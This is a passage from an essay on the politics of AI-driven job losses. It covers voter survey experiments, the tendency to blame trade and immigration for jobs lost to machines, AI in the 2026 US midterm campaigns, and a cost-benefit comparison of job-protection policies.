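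Everyone then gave their views on policy and could offer to sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org. The table shows the difference in percentage points from people who read no statement. In that group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
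|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

Only the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign, so Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicizing AI reduces political mobilization is too broad. The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what a politician worried about jobs would say, persuaded more people that the government should act but did not clearly affect how many would sign.

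The statements mostly weakened the views people already held. The pessimistic statement made optimists worry about jobs, and the optimistic one reassured pessimists. The drop in willingness to sign came mainly from people who had no clear view beforehand. Someone who has just learned that AI could either create or destroy jobs may reasonably hesitate to demand a particular remedy.

People may also doubt that governments can do much about machines. Researchers who studied American counties between 2000 and 2016 found that turnout in presidential elections was 0.64 percentage points lower for each extra robot per thousand workers. Competition from Chinese imports did not have this effect.

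The petition result is weaker evidence than it appears. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only about 3% did, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the statements. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements' effects on policy views had disappeared. The statements also came from an invented politician, while voters usually hear about AI from politicians they already like or dislike.

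By contrast, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* concludes that politicians could easily exploit the partisan divide over AI. The two conclusions are compatible, because a party may know which voters fear AI without knowing how to get them to act. Party loyalties can also change opinions quickly. Pew's surveys found that Democrats and Republicans had similarly favorable views of free trade agreements in 2014. By 2017–2018, after Donald Trump had campaigned against such agreements, more than two thirds of Democrats but barely a third of Republicans viewed them favorably.

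Battiston and colleagues finished their main survey on November 4, 2024, when few politicians were campaigning on AI. People are easier to sway on a subject they have heard little about. The experiment therefore helps explain why parties avoided AI in 2024, but it is weak evidence about voters who have since heard about AI for a year from candidates and AI companies.

### Blaming trade and immigrants

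Politicians who want to talk about lost jobs can blame trade or immigration instead of automation. Battiston and colleagues cite an earlier study in which candidates won less support by promising to protect workers from automation than by promising to protect them from immigration or jobs moving abroad.

People seem to prefer AI to offshoring. Magistro and colleagues asked 6,000 Americans and Canadians to compare scenarios in which either AI or offshoring changed jobs and prices. The preference for AI was especially strong among Democrats. In every scenario, respondents cared at least as much about changes in prices as about changes in employment.

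This result is hard to reconcile with make-work bias, because people who judged an economy only by its jobs would have ignored the prices. Prices mattered less in Stantcheva's experiment on trade, but fewer than half of her respondents believed that trade had lowered prices. Magistro and colleagues, by contrast, told people what would happen to prices. Voters may care a great deal about lower prices but not expect AI to bring them.

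Automation may be behind some of the anger at foreigners. Using a 2016 national election survey, the political scientist Nicole Wu found that workers whose jobs machines were likely to take over were more opposed to free trade agreements and immigration than other workers, even after accounting for education, party and competition from imports. The pattern also appeared among people such as teachers and waiters, who don't compete with imports. Of the survey's 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem, only three mentioned automation or technology. Diana Mutz, another political scientist, has argued that Americans blame trade for factory job losses that were mostly caused by machines.

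Wu's results don't prove that people were blaming the wrong cause. The risk scores were forecasts, so many of the workers had not yet lost anything to automation. Workers whose jobs were already heavily automated were, if anything, more supportive of trade, although Wu notes that these were the people who had kept their jobs. Blaming trade is also partly correct, since some American factory workers did lose their jobs to competition from China.

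Correcting people's beliefs about what threatens jobs may not change the policies they want. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that in three studies by Baobao Zhang, people who learned that automation was the greater threat to jobs did not change their views on trade or immigration. Some voters who want to limit immigration because of AI may therefore still want to after hearing that immigrants aren't replacing them at work.

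Voters may also care where a technology comes from. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) found that emphasizing that automation technology came from abroad shifted people's demands toward tariffs, while emphasizing that jobs had moved elsewhere within the country shifted them toward redistribution. European politicians could therefore present American AI as a foreign threat, which would be harder for American politicians to do.

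### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

In 2026, AI became a common subject of American campaign ads, though most of them were not about jobs. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted only two ads by Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. In 2026 it found such messages in 136 races for Congress and governor, with estimated spending of $60 million. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. The group wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it has reason to emphasize how widely campaigns used it.

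Some candidates appealed to the feeling that others would get the gains from AI. In Pennsylvania, the Democrat Paige Cognetti ran an ad about big companies that had "taken what they wanted and left us with their mess" (Garekar, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*, 2026). The Democratic group Tomorrow Together spent $4 million attacking Republicans in four districts, including Cognetti's opponent. These Republicans had voted in 2025 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years (Curi, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, 2026). The Senate later removed that provision, 99 to 1.

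Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue in the election and tied it to jobs and affordability, according to Curi's *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026). But two of his main proposals, a new federal agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, mostly address safety. The ban would not stop a support agent from losing a job to software that falls far short of superintelligence.

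Rival groups funded by supporters and opponents of stricter AI rules spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their ads largely avoided AI. They apparently expected other subjects to win more votes, and the polls suggest they were right. Before the election, respondents to an AP-NORC survey ranked living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*). Afterwards, only 1% of voters told the Republican polling firm Cygnal that AI had driven their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

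However, the same poll found that voters put AI companies and data centers among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests related to data centers. Participants in Cygnal's focus groups called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works." Many voters were also worried about electricity bills and water, so these votes can't all count as votes about jobs. Blocking a data center also does little to protect a county's jobs, because employers there can use data centers elsewhere.

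### Which proposals would protect jobs

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders published a staff report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The estimate came from asking ChatGPT which jobs machines could do, so it is closer to a measure of AI exposure than to a forecast. The report recommended a tax on robots and a 32-hour workweek without a pay cut. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers.

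Unions have asked for more specific protection. After their 2023 strike, Hollywood writers won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts won limits on automation in their 2025 contract, and the Teamsters union has backed state bills that would require a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks. McCoy (2026) sees labor struggles and local coalitions as a way forward for opponents of AI in *The Fight Against Big Tech’s AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms*.

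| Proposal | Effect on job losses | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on robots (Sanders) | Delays some, or raises money for those who lose | Little |
| 32-hour week without a pay cut (Sanders) | Uncertain, since it raises the cost of an hour's work | None |
| Halt to new data centers (Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez) | May slow new uses of AI, but doesn't remove software already in use | May delay more powerful systems |
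| Ban on superintelligence (El-Sayed) | Prevents the most extreme losses | Direct |
| Human drivers in self-driving trucks (Teamsters) | Direct, for truck drivers | Some, if drivers can prevent crashes |
| Employers' reports of layoffs caused by AI (Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner) | None directly, but shows where help is needed | None |

The last proposal, a bill from November 2025, would be difficult to enforce. A firm that stops hiring because its software has improved has no layoffs to report, and it may honestly attribute the change to weak sales. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Michigan and elsewhere, told Mills that younger union members were worried about the careers they were just starting. Asked how policymakers could help, he mentioned training and possible rules on layoffs but admitted that there was not yet "a robust policy response."

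### The cost of being wrong

Governments have to decide before they know who is right about jobs. They could do too little and leave millions of people without help, or restrict AI to prevent losses that would never have happened. Suppose that large job losses would do $1 trillion of lasting harm, such as lost homes and ruined health, and that a strong policy would prevent half of that harm but cost $20 billion whether or not the losses come. The $20 billion excludes payments to workers, because those move money from some people to others. The table shows the total cost in billions of dollars.

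| | No strong policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Large job losses | 1,000 | 520 |
| No large job losses | 0 | 20 |

The economists in Karger and colleagues' study gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance. If large job losses were just as likely, the expected cost would be $140 billion without the policy (0.14 × 1,000) and $90 billion with it (0.14 × 520 + 0.86 × 20). The policy would be worth having even though it would probably turn out to be unnecessary. Rapid progress might not cause large job losses, so their true chance may be lower, but in this example the policy is worth its cost at any chance above 4%:

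chance of large losses × harm prevented > cost of the policy

A restriction on AI that prevented the same harm but cost $200 billion would be worth having only if the chance of large losses were above 40%. Someone who thinks the pessimists are probably wrong could therefore be right to support insurance for workers and oppose a broad restriction on AI. But generous benefits can discourage people from looking for work, and if that raised the cost of insurance above $70 billion, it would no longer be worth having at a 14% chance of large losses.

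A needless restriction could cost far more than $200 billion. In every group that Karger and colleagues surveyed, the typical participant expected the American economy to grow about 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts. If AI accounted for the extra half point and restrictions prevented that growth for ten years, output would then be nearly 5% lower, a loss of about $1.5 trillion a year in an economy of today's size. Workers would bear some of that loss through lower pay, and patients might wait longer for new medicines.

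These calculations cover only jobs. A slowdown that also gave engineers time to make AI safer would have a second benefit, which might justify it even if no jobs were at risk.

Governments can reduce the risk of both overreacting and underreacting to AI by passing a law now that takes effect only if large job losses occur. The United States already extends unemployment benefits automatically in states where unemployment rises far enough. An AI law could add wage insurance and longer benefits when the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job falls below a set level. It would cost little if the losses never came, and voters who doubt politicians' promises could see in advance what they would receive. But it wouldn't help the young people who are already struggling to enter exposed occupations, because there are too few of them to push the national share below that level.
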